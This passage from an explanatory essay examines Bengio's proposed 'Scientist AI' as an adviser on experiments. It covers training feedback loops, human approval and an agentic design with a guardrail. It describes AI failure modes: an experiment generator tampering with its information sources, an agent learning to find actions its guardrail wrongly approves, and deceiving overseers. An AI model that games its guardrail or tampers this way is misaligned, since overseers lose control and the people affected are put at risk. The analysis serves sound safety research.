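Cell biologists can easily manage five rounds of experiments. GPT-5 and Ginkgo's staff went through six in six months. A wheat breeder who gets one harvest a year would need five years for five rounds, and might reasonably stop after two. A trial of a stroke drug can take several years, so researchers may get only two or three rounds in a career. Astronomers and climate scientists can't intervene on stars or the whole climate, so an adviser can mostly suggest where to point the instruments.

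### Getting the results back into the system

The system can use the results of one round of experiments to plan the next only if it receives them before planning. In an April 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that developers would currently have to retrain or fine-tune the Scientist AI on new observations. Alternatively, they could include the results in the question they ask it. He expects the system to benefit from other companies' research on continual learning, which aims to let a model absorb new information as it arrives.

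Retraining a very large model after every round would be slow and expensive. Including the results in the next query is much quicker, but it brings the system closer to being an agent. According to the 2025 proposal, developers could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations into its next query. The proposed design avoids this for safety reasons when the system is meant to be non-agentic.

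Giving an adviser its earlier suggestions and their results creates a mild form of the same loop. The Predictor still stores nothing between questions, and people decide what to run and what to report. But someone has to record the suggestions and results so that the second round can build on the first.

### Do proposals bring back the feedback?

Consequence-invariant training is supposed to prevent a model's effects on the world from shaping the model. When a model advises people on experiments, its suggestions affect what they measure, and those measurements become training data.

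*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* replies that these measurements can be used only in later training runs, so the current run doesn't reward the Predictor for manipulating what people will collect next. The paper's formal model allows a Predictor's outputs to influence its successor's training data but never its own.

This deals with the simplest version of the worry, in which a Predictor suggests a pointless experiment that happens to make the world easier to predict. The Predictor would get no credit for this, because its training ended before anyone ran the experiment.

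The reply is about the Predictor, though, and the experiment generator is a separate network. Training rewards the generator for a predicted consequence of its outputs, which is how much people would learn. The reward comes from simulated experiments, so real outcomes never affect it within a run, but the network is still trained to prefer some results to others. The 2026 paper requires any selection outside the Predictor to follow explicit criteria that people can audit. Information gain is an explicit criterion, but it is harder to audit what a neural network has learned to do to score well on it.

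Bengio and colleagues warned of this kind of danger in 2025, writing that a system designing experiments might try to tamper with the sources of information gain. For example, a system could become certain how many of a city's restaurants will close this year by studying their accounts or by closing them all. A generator scored on uncertainty about the number of closures might favour closing them all. It would have less incentive to do so if the score measured uncertainty about *why* restaurants close.

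Their remedy is to exclude tampering from the experiments the system may consider, and to have it treat its own computations as outside the hypothetical world. This should rule out plans that work by altering the system's own code. But there are many other ways to interfere with a source of information, and someone has to recognise each one before excluding it.

Another problem arises across training runs. Suppose a research institute tries two versions of the system. One suggests large, careful trials that mostly find nothing, while the other suggests small trials that often produce striking results, many of them due to chance. If the institute keeps the version that led to more publications, it has selected a model by its effects, even though nothing went wrong in either training run. A training algorithm can't enforce the rule against such selection, and an institute would naturally want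 to keep the version that seemed to be making discoveries.

Proposals can also preserve a mistake without any selection. If only the harm and gene models remain, and the system rates the simpler harm model 1,024 times as probable, the expected gain from feeding the additive to one volunteer is only 0.0007 bits. The gain would be about 200 times as large if the two models were equally likely.

The generator would rarely suggest the trial, so the next dataset wouldn't include it, and the next version would start with the same misplaced confidence. People could break the cycle by running some experiments that the system rates as not worth running. Choosing experiments at random is inefficient, but it doesn't depend on the system correctly identifying its own likely errors.

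The safety argument assumes that whoever collects the data doesn't choose it to steer the system towards harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* considers such steering difficult to do on purpose and very unlikely to happen by accident, and leaves deliberate attempts outside its scope. This assessment may be right for a dataset drawn from all of human writing, but it is less obviously right for a field where a large share of new data comes from experiments that earlier versions of the system suggested.

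### Approving what nobody can assess

Human approval makes experiments safer only if the people approving them can recognise a bad one. Most people could judge a proposal to feed an additive to ten volunteers. A proposal to change five genes in a soil bacterium is harder to judge, and nobody could have judged Ginkgo's tens of thousands of mixtures one by one.

Reviewers could ask the system to explain itself. Bengio and colleagues want users to be able to question any step in its justifications, in as much detail as they like, but expect that the most precise answer to a question will often remain uninterpretable, much like an expert's intuition.

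Reviewers could also rely on the guardrail, but Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the same neural network would answer both users' questions and the safety questions. If the network underestimates how easily a modified virus spreads, the same error may let a dangerous experiment pass the safety check. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests supplementing the Scientist AI's assessments with different kinds of controls that are at least partly independent of it. A biosafety committee with its own evidence about viruses would be one example.

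If nothing goes wrong for a year, reviewers may start approving whatever the system suggests. The arrangement would then have most of the risks of a system that runs its own experiments, and it would still be slower.

### Delay, lost detail and competitors

How much people slow the experiments depends on what they have to approve. Suppose a robot can run one round of toxicity tests a day. Without waiting for approval, it can narrow the threshold dose to about 0.001 with ten tests in ten days. If a committee has to approve each test at a weekly meeting, the same ten tests take ten weeks. Testing 31 doses at a time would cut this to two weeks, but would use 62 tests. Batches save time but require more tests, which is more acceptable for cells in a dish than for patients.

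A committee could also approve a range of experiments in advance, such as every dose below some limit, and let the robot choose within it. This removes nearly all the delay, but the system is then running its own experiments inside the approved range. That may be acceptable for a narrow system, such as one that knows about toxicology but not much else. Bengio and colleagues think that networks specialised in one field may be enough for most research, and that developers could train them on the outputs of a larger Scientist AI.

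People may leave out details when they report results to the system. If they change an experiment, as the people working with Robin did, the system needs a record of the change and of any failed attempts.

Under the 2026 design, a direct measurement can enter the dataset as a fact, but a technician's summary enters only as a record of what the technician wrote. Laboratories would therefore give the system more information if they sent the raw instrument readings along with the summary.

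Competition may be the largest practical problem. A company that lets its AI system run a laboratory overnight doesn't have to wait for a committee. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that competition between companies, and between countries, makes them take risks they would otherwise avoid. He expects most companies to adopt a safe method if it is equally capable, and he thinks the Scientist AI may even reason better than current systems. Better reasoning would improve its predictions from the same data, but a competitor that runs its own experiments would soon have data that the Scientist AI lacks.

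Cost is another obstacle. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, estimated that using the Scientist AI to monitor another model would roughly double the computing cost, because a company would have to train two models. Bengio agreed, though he thought a specialised guardrail might need less computing. Wiblin's summary of the interview also reports critics' view that other AI systems are advancing so fast that the Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

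### An agent built on the same Predictor

Bengio's longer-term answer to such competition, he said in the April interview, is to follow the guardrail with an agentic Scientist AI that has the same kind of safety guarantees. Developers would use the Predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose actions based on these estimates.

Wiblin asked about the old worry that AI systems which only answer questions will be less intelligent because they can't run experiments. Bengio answered that predicting well from the available data and deciding which new data to collect are separate problems. A good Predictor can be turned into an estimator of information gain, and an agent built on it could look for informative experiments while a guardrail kept it from harming people. He added that "you now enter into the realm of agentic systems".

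The 2025 paper used the research cycle to argue that science may not need agents, because people would run the experiments. A year later, Bengio changed the emphasis by classing the choice of experiments as agentic. The two positions are compatible if a generator that only makes suggestions counts as very slightly agentic. But then the argument that the system is safe because it has no goals applies only to the Predictor, and the parts around it need a separate safety argument.

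Bengio outlined a possible design in which one network serves as both the agent and its guardrail, with the two trained together. If developers train them separately, a clever agent can learn to find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves, much as people find prompts that get around a chatbot's rules. The network would also estimate how reliable its answers are, and training would avoid optimising the agent's choices wherever the guardrail was unsure.

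He said that such an agent would have an exponentially small probability of achieving a "challenging and harmful" goal, meaning one that a network with random settings could reach only by incredible luck. The guarantee would require training a model from scratch, at a cost comparable to that of today's largest models. Fine-tuning an existing model might make it more honest, but would not provide the guarantee.

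The mathematics is less developed for the agent than for the Predictor. The safety paper that followed in July leaves to future work both agents built on the Predictor and the question of whether its guarantee holds when several Predictors interact.

Even if the guarantee carried over, it would not suit an experimenter well. It concerns harms that take many coordinated errors, such as deceiving the system's overseers for months, while a laboratory accident may take only one error. The July paper also excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data, and people run experiments mostly where data are lacking. An agent with no hidden goals could still release a dangerous virus because nobody, including the agent, knew it was dangerous.
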